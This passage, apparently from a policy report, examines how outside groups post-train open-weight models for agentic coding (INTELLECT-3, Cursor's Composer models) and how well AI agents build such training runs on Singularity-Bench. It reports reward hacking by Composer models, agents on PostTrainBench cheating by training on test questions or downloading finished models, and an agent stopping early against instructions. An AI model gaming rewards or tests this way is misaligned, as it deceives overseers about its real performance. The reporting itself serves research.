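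| Benchmark | GLM-4.5-Air, trained by Z.ai | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 84.6 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 61.5 | 69.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 73.9 | 81.9 |

Prime Intellect scored higher on these tests than the developer had from the same base model, and its scores were still rising when it stopped training. But none of the tests measures long-horizon work. LLMBase's *Prime Intellect Models*, which copies results from the testing company Artificial Analysis, lists only 9.1% on Terminal-Bench Hard and 26.6% on Tau2, a test of customer-service agents. The run is strong evidence that outsiders can supply missing training in reasoning, but much weaker evidence that they can do so for agent work. It also relied on reasoning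 from DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning, so Prime Intellect did not do all of a developer's work itself.

### Composer 2: more pretraining, then reinforcement learning

Cursor chose between three open-weight models, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. It tested what they knew about programming, how well they could reconstruct a file after many edits, and how well they predicted Cursor's private code. It ignored agent benchmarks because it had found that reinforcement learning can drastically change a model's agent abilities. Cursor picked Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion per token. It had the best score for programming knowledge and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

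The smaller projects depended on a starting model that already worked as an agent, but Cursor could afford enough reinforcement learning to choose its starting model for its knowledge instead.

Cursor first continued the model's pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, on a large dataset of mostly code. Most of this training used sequences of 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase at 256,000 tokens and some fine-tuning on coding tasks followed. To check that the extra pretraining would help later, Cursor gave a 30-billion-parameter Alibaba model three amounts of it, then the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better also earned more reward.

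In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor compares a model to a storage drive with a limited number of bits. A company that sells only a coding tool can give more of that space to code.

Cursor's reinforcement learning method resembled GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Cursor updated all the weights and never trained on the same task twice. When an attempt became too long, the model wrote a summary and continued from it. The final reward applied to every token in the attempt, including the summaries, so the model learned which details to keep.

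Cursor also penalized long attempts, using

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

where x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the penalty is 2 for x = 3 and 6 for x = 15, so five times the effort costs three times as much. This encourages the model to finish easy requests quickly without stopping early on hard ones. Cursor added other rewards when it noticed bad habits, such as writing long reasoning into code comments or using nothing but the terminal.

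### The product as the environment

Cursor trained Composer 2 in the same harness its customers use, so it didn't have to imitate anyone else's software. The tools were connected to a separate copy of Cursor's production servers. Each attempt ran in a virtual machine with a full development setup, including a browser. Cursor already used the platform that managed these machines to run its cloud agents, and a single cluster can handle hundreds of thousands of machines at once.

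The tasks followed the mix of work that people commonly do in Cursor. The report doesn't say how many came from customers' sessions. For its internal test, CursorBench, the company used requests from its own engineers. These require changing a median of 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and its multilingual version, but their descriptions are much shorter than those in the other two tests. In one task, the user briefly reports that a successful retry still ends in an error. The agent has to search production logs full of unrelated warnings to find a fault in the tool that converts the code.

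In a separate process, Cursor trains on how real users respond, because it says simulating users is much harder than simulating the computer. This process lets it release a new version every five hours. For the earlier Composer 1.5, a daily.dev summary reports that the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The model also learned to exploit the reward by making broken tool calls, which avoided negative rewards, and by asking unnecessary questions, which delayed risky edits.

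An outside group without a popular product can't collect this kind of feedback for anything close to the GPU budgets of the smaller runs.

### What Cursor disclosed about compute

Cursor did not mention Kimi when it announced Composer 2, and admitted the connection after users noticed it. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, then said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model was spent on the base and the rest on Cursor's training, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, started from the same version of Kimi, and The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* puts Cursor's share of the compute at 85%.

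These shares allow a rough estimate. Suppose Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on 15 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a large model of its generation. At six operations per active parameter per token, training would have taken 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Cursor would have used three times as many for Composer 2, or about 6 million H100-hours if each GPU performed 400 trillion operations a second.

| | INTELLECT-3 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
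|---|---|---|---|
| What the company disclosed | 512 H200s for two months, including experiments | About three-quarters of the final model's compute | 85% of the compute |
| Inferred GPU-hours | At most 737,000 (H200) | About 6 million (H100) | About 11 million (H100) |
| Inferred cost, Nov 2026 prices | At most $3.4 million | About $24 million | About $44 million |

The Composer figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. If Moonshot used twice as many tokens as assumed, they would double. Cursor's newer chips would lower the cost, while reinforcement learning would raise it, because GPUs do fewer useful operations per second when they generate text. The estimate fits the little that is known about Cursor's hardware. Notes by AI Engineer on a talk about the first Composer describe training across thousands of GPUs, and 6 million GPU-hours is equal to about 2,800 GPUs running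 for three months.

### What the extra money bought

Cursor tested Kimi and Composer 2 in its own harness. The table also gives Moonshot's published scores for Kimi.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |

The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual is close to zero if Moonshot's own score is the right baseline. The gain on Terminal-Bench is at least 11 points with either baseline. The largest gain is on CursorBench, but that benchmark measures work by Cursor's engineers in Cursor's product, which is what the training imitated.

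The small runs gained about as many points. Arctic-SWE, for example, gained 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified for a few thousand dollars. But points are harder to gain on a model that already solves the easier tasks, and Cursor ended up with a much more capable agent. On CursorBench, Composer 2 beat Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2) and came close to GPT-5.4 (63.9). Artificial Analysis later ranked Composer 2.5 third among coding agents in independent tests, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

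The training also seems to have taught the model to solve new problems. Its average score and its chance of at least one success in many attempts both rose throughout Cursor's run. If reinforcement learning only made a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find, as some researchers argue, the average score should rise while the chance of at least one success stays flat.

Spending more also led to new kinds of failure. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 and found that the newer model was more prone to reward hacking. It needed other agents to monitor the training and detect the reward hacking.

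Composer is the clearest case of an outside group bringing released weights close to the frontier in long coding tasks, which matters for any limit on developers' training. It doesn't show that tens of millions of dollars would be enough to do this from a model with no agent training, because Kimi K2.5, the model Cursor started from, already solved almost half of Terminal-Bench. But Cursor ignored agent benchmarks when choosing a model, which suggests it thought its own training could replace most of that ability.

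### Whether these companies are still outsiders

Both companies count as outside groups because they started from somebody else's weights, but both had substantial resources. Prime Intellect has venture funding, including from Intel Capital, and spent six months experimenting with its training methods before the release. If all 22 authors worked on the project for those six months at $200,000 a year each, their time cost $2.2 million. Another group could now download the software, data and environments. It might repeat the final run for under $1 million if it had people who could keep 60 machines working.

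Cursor's report lists 54 contributors, whose time would cost $10.8 million a year at the same salary. One of them, Naman Jain, was also on DeepSWE's team, as was Ameen Patel, an INTELLECT-3 author. People with this experience seem to be scarce, since the same names appear in several of the main projects.

Cursor had raised $2.3 billion the year before and reportedly had more than $2 billion in annual revenue, but it also needed other companies. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under a commercial agreement. Fireworks also ran the generation for the reinforcement learning. A regulator could find a run of this size much more easily than Arctic-SWE's run on a single machine, and could approach the hosting company as well as the trainer.

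In April 2026, SpaceX announced plans to buy Cursor for $60 billion. By June, Cursor had presented a model with more than 1.5 trillion parameters, pretrained on over 100,000 GPUs, according to 机器之心's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026). Cursor now develops large models itself, so a limit on how developers train would apply to it directly.

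## Singularity-Bench: whether AI agents can supply the missing expertise

Engineers who can keep a run like INTELLECT-3 or Composer 2 working are scarce, so an outside group might try to replace some of them with an AI agent. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well agents do this kind of work. The team was led from Carnegie Mellon University and is separate from the Meta team that built small substitutes for Kaggle competitions. The benchmark compares agents' results with systems built by people on six AI development jobs, including agentic reinforcement learning on an open-weight model.

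### Twelve hours on four GPUs

The agent has to train GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from Z.ai, to do coding work in a terminal. It has 12 hours, four GB300s (newer NVIDIA chips than the B200) and no internet access. It also receives 655 training tasks with graders, a program that runs commands in sandboxes, a fixed harness and a minimal training framework. It has to build the rest of the system, which generates multi-turn attempts, converts the rewards into weight updates and sends the new weights back to the generation engine. The rules forbid imitation, so any improvement has to come from reinforcement learning.

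The score is the average of two success rates. The first is on 73 terminal tasks like those used in training, which the agent may use to check its progress but not for training. The second is on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified that the agent never sees. For comparison, the team ran the published recipe for this model from Miles, RadixArk's training framework, on the same tasks and hardware for the same 12 hours.

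| Who built the training system | Terminal tasks solved, of 73 | SWE-bench problems solved, of 100 | Score | Cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (untrained model) | 32 | 33 | 0.384 | – |
| People (Miles recipe) | 48 | 42 | 0.539 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45 | 45 | 0.533 | $61.51 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46 | 43 | 0.530 | $10.86 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50 | 35 | 0.517 | $84.83 |

Some of these counts are calculated from the published scores. The three agents, all using closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, came close to the human-built system. Almost all of Opus 5's gain came from the terminal tasks, while Opus 5.5 gained about as many solved problems on SWE-bench as on the tasks that resembled its training.

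The cost of model use doesn't include the GPUs. Four GPUs running for 12 hours use 48 GPU-hours, which cost $384 at the B200 price, though that price is probably too low for a GB300. The whole job therefore cost about $395 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $445 with Opus 5.5. An engineer on $200,000 a year earns the $61.51 spent on Opus 5.5 in under 40 minutes.

### What the successful agents did

The successful agents updated the weights many times and made sure those updates had an effect. Their submitted models had gone through 60 to 98 updates, compared with 108 for Miles.

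A weight update can easily be lost to rounding. Models usually store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, the values it can store are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of 0.000001 has no effect, however often the trainer repeats it. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol kept a 32-bit copy of the weights they trained, in which small changes add up. Opus 5 made larger updates instead, so fewer were lost.

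Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also independently decided to train only 1.5 billion of the 29.9 billion parameters, mainly the attention layers and the experts that process every token. At the usual 16 bytes per trained parameter and two per frozen one, this takes about 81 gigabytes of memory instead of 478. Opus 5.5 could therefore train on one GPU and generate attempts on the other three. It sent the changed weights to the generation engine in 0.8 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for Opus 5, which trained every parameter.

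Opus 5.5 also saved attempts by running each task four times, then four more times only if the first four had mixed results. This halves the number of attempts on tasks that the model always or never solves. All three agents measured how much token probabilities differed between the training and generation engines, and either corrected for the difference or rejected updates when it was too large.

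The agents built on open-weight models did much worse. Each ran in one of two harnesses, OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code.

| Model and harness | Score | Cost of model use | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Codex | 0.442 | $1.03 | One update, and the export lost the trained expert weights |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Code | 0.437 | $0.91 | 73 updates without improvement on the agent's own test |
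| Kimi K3, Claude Code | 0.422 | $12.28 | Learning rate stuck at an early value, and rounding erased most changes |
| Kimi K3, Codex | 0.415 | $21.82 | Learning rate stuck at an early value |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 0.410 | $8.23 | Four updates |
| GLM 5.3, Codex | 0.399 | $4.93 | Two updates, and the agent stopped after 1.5 hours |
| MiniMax M3, Claude Code | 0.392 | $4.61 | Three updates |
| MiniMax M3, Codex | 0.182 | $11.60 | Almost all attempts came from the untrained model, and the training records lacked tool results |

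The first seven scores are above the untrained model's 0.384, but the gains are small enough to be chance. The last agent made the model much worse. Its version solved only nine SWE-bench problems and often kept reasoning until it ran out of tokens. The agents mostly failed because of bugs and early stopping. An experienced engineer would probably have noticed these problems within a few hours, but none of the agents did.

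### How far the result can be trusted

The test is too small to show that the best agents equal the human-built system. Opus 5.5's model and the Miles model each solved 18 problems that the other missed. With that many disagreements among 173 problems, chance could hide a real difference of about seven points, almost half of the gain from training.

The results also come from one training run per agent, and another part of the benchmark suggests that a second run could turn out quite differently. There, Zhou and colleagues had agents build software to serve a large model, and repeated the task at five levels of reasoning effort. Opus 5.5 beat the human-built software at three levels and GPT-6.1 Sol beat it at only one, and more effort didn't reliably help. At the lowest level, Opus 5.5 stopped after 3.8 hours despite instructions to use all 12.

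The human baseline could probably have been stronger. Two members of the team work at RadixArk, so they should know how to run Miles. But the recipe was written for eight H200s, and the team reports only adapting it to the new machine, harness and rules, not searching for better settings. Opus 5.5, by contrast, tested its model six times during training and submitted an earlier version instead of the last. A skilled engineer with the same 12 hours might have improved on the recipe too.

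Singularity-Bench's single 12-hour budget matters because some failures appear only later. In Arctic-SWE's stress test, formatting errors brought training down after about 210 updates, while Opus 5.5 made 111 updates in total on Singularity-Bench. Singularity-Bench also ran on one machine, so the agents never had to deal with the network faults and crashed machines that Prime Intellect and Cursor faced. GPT-6.1 Sol cut off each round of attempts after five minutes and discarded unfinished groups. That worked on these tasks but would throw away most attempts at writing a software package, which averaged 29 minutes in SWE-MILE.

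Building a training system without the internet is harder than an outside group's task, since the group can download Miles or prime-rl. The agents may also have memorised parts of such public software during their own training. The more useful finding for a group is that a good agent can recognise problems such as lost updates and mismatched engines, which also arise when adapting published software to a new model.

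In one Singularity-Bench test, the agent chooses data from about 1.1 terabytes of public text to prepare a 1-billion-parameter base model for a fixed stage of reinforcement learning. Opus 5.5's version scored 0.319 after that stage, compared with 0.175 for a published human recipe and 0.095 with no preparation. Opus 5.5 trained the model on complete solutions in the format that the grader expected, while over half the tokens in the human recipe were raw web text and code. Three of the weaker agents produced models that did worse than the unprepared one. The questions need only a single answer, so the test shows skill in preparing data but not in making long tasks.

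### Agents that build the environment too

For the reinforcement learning job, Zhou's team supplied the tasks, graders and sandboxes, which are the more expensive part of many projects. NVIDIA's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills*, published in July 2026, describes an agent that also built the environment. NVIDIA had Codex, running GPT-5.5, write a program that draws coloured stars and asks a model to count the stars of each colour. Codex then trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small Alibaba model that can read images, on a single 48-gigabyte GPU. Accuracy rose from 25.0% to 96.9%, and the best result took under an hour.

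That gain came from supervised fine-tuning, which the agent suggested after GRPO had failed to improve accuracy in an earlier session. Supervised fine-tuning was easy here because the program that draws the stars can also supply the correct answer for each image. The test had 64 images, so the model went from 16 correct to 62. It answered each question in one step, so the result is weak evidence about long tasks, which don't automatically come with correct answers or a reliable grader.

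NVIDIA had also given the agent written instructions for running experiments and keeping notes, and an existing environment to copy from. Even so, the company warns that agents can forget their goal in long sessions, stop early after a follow-up question, or keep repeating runs too small to show anything. It recommends that a person review the plan before a long run starts.

Dan Austin, a software engineer, trained an open-weight model specifically for this work. His project, ai-trains-ai, has two levels of reinforcement learning. An agent based on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B receives a description of a skill and writes an environment, a grader, a dataset and the training settings. The prime-rl framework then uses these to train a smaller model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. The smaller model's score on a hidden test becomes part of the agent's reward.

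The agent learned from about 1,750 such training jobs. On a type of task left out of its training, its average reward rose from 0.399 to 0.545, then fell back to 0.49 as training continued. Each average covers only ten tries, as Austin points out under the username Danau5tin in *ai-trains-ai trainer agent (LoRA adapter, step 34)*. According to *AI Trains AI* (2026), an independent article about the project, 35% of the reward was for submitting valid jobs with few errors, and the agent improved at that first. Later it learned to pick the larger of the two small models, and by the end it did so in 95% of jobs. The quality of the trained models rose too, but the agent chose only within limits that Austin had set.

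In an earlier version of the project, the hidden test looked for the names of the tools in the wrong place, so the model never earned the tool-use part of the score, which had a weight of 0.4. The reward rose anyway. The project's early software tests missed the mistake because they used data in a different format from the real runs. Austin had to discard the trained versions and start again. *AI Trains AI* adds that Claude Fable 5 wrote all the project's code, so using a capable model did not prevent the mistake.

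### Tasks and graders at scale

Agents now write training tasks for large projects as well. The agents in *CodeMidas* (2026) write a task and a hidden test from a program's source code alone, so they can use repositories with no suitable pull requests. In *AREX-2* (2026), a model reads a machine-learning repository, finds its performance metric, and creates a task to improve that metric, along with a scoring script and a sandbox. DeepSeek, a major developer of open-weight models, also has several specialised agents build coding environments together, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

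Writing many tasks is easier than writing good ones. *AutoGym* (2026) reports that when a model writes a task in one go, models of similar ability can often solve it, because only the wording is complicated. Xiaomi checks the environments for its MiMo model by running them, inspecting attempts and attacking the graders, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). In *LEGO-RL* (2026), some graders applied the reference fix themselves, so the reward no longer depended on what the model had done.

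Agents can find many of these faults, as they did in Arctic-SWE's audit, where the agent based each verdict on code it had run. They are less reliable when there is nothing to run. A model that misunderstands what a lawyer needs may repeat the mistake in the task, the rubric and the check of the rubric. Some groups therefore still pay for human work, even in coding. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) used 1,700 tasks from the data company Surge AI, with requirements and hidden checks written by experts.

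### How much hired expertise an agent replaces

AI agents can now do much of the systems engineering for a training run on one machine with ready-made tasks. DeepSWE's eight main contributors would have cost about $133,000 for a month's work. A group could have Opus 5.5 do the Singularity-Bench job ten times for about $4,500, a little more than one engineer earns in a week, and keep the best result. The group would need a separate set of tasks to compare the ten results fairly. It would also need somebody who can tell when a rising reward comes from a broken grader, but one such person may now be enough where DeepSWE needed several.

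Agents do worse when they have to do a developer's whole job. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent ten hours and one GPU to turn a base model into a useful one, by imitation or any other training method. In March, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own versions. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports newer results for one of the base models, SmolLM3-3B, where GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5% and the developer's version 44.8%. The developer had far more computing time, so the gap doesn't measure skill alone.

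### If the provider refuses to help

Anthropic and OpenAI run their models on their own servers and could refuse to help with agent training. If they had refused in *Singularity-Bench*, a group would have had only the remaining AI helpers, whose training runs achieved almost nothing. A government that limited agent training could ask these companies to enforce the limit, as it could ask a hosted service such as Tinker.

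Such a refusal would be hard to apply narrowly. A request to fix a training loop looks the same whether it comes from a university, a company improving its customer-service agent, or a group trying to get around the limit. A group could also split the work into ordinary programming questions. Once an agent has written a working system, the group can keep and publish the code, so later refusals would matter less.

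Open-weight helpers are also closer to closed ones on easier jobs. *TrainExplorer* reports scores of 30.3% for Kimi K3 and 30.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested several helpers on PostTrainBench under the same conditions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 36.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 27.8%, though GPT-5.5 ran at only medium reasoning effort. DeepSeek's model did poorly on Singularity-Bench, probably because it had to build a reinforcement learning system there, while PostTrainBench also allows simple fine-tuning. A group that downloads a working framework would avoid part of that difficulty.

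The skill can also be copied into an open-weight model. Gao and colleagues had agents turn datasets from research papers into 281 model-training tasks, then recorded frontier models working on them in sessions of at most five hours. Fine-tuning Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on just 324 successful sessions raised its PostTrainBench score from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above GPT-5.5's. Nobody has shown that the same method would teach an open-weight model to build a reinforcement learning system. A group that wanted to try would need to record the closed models while their providers still allow this kind of work.
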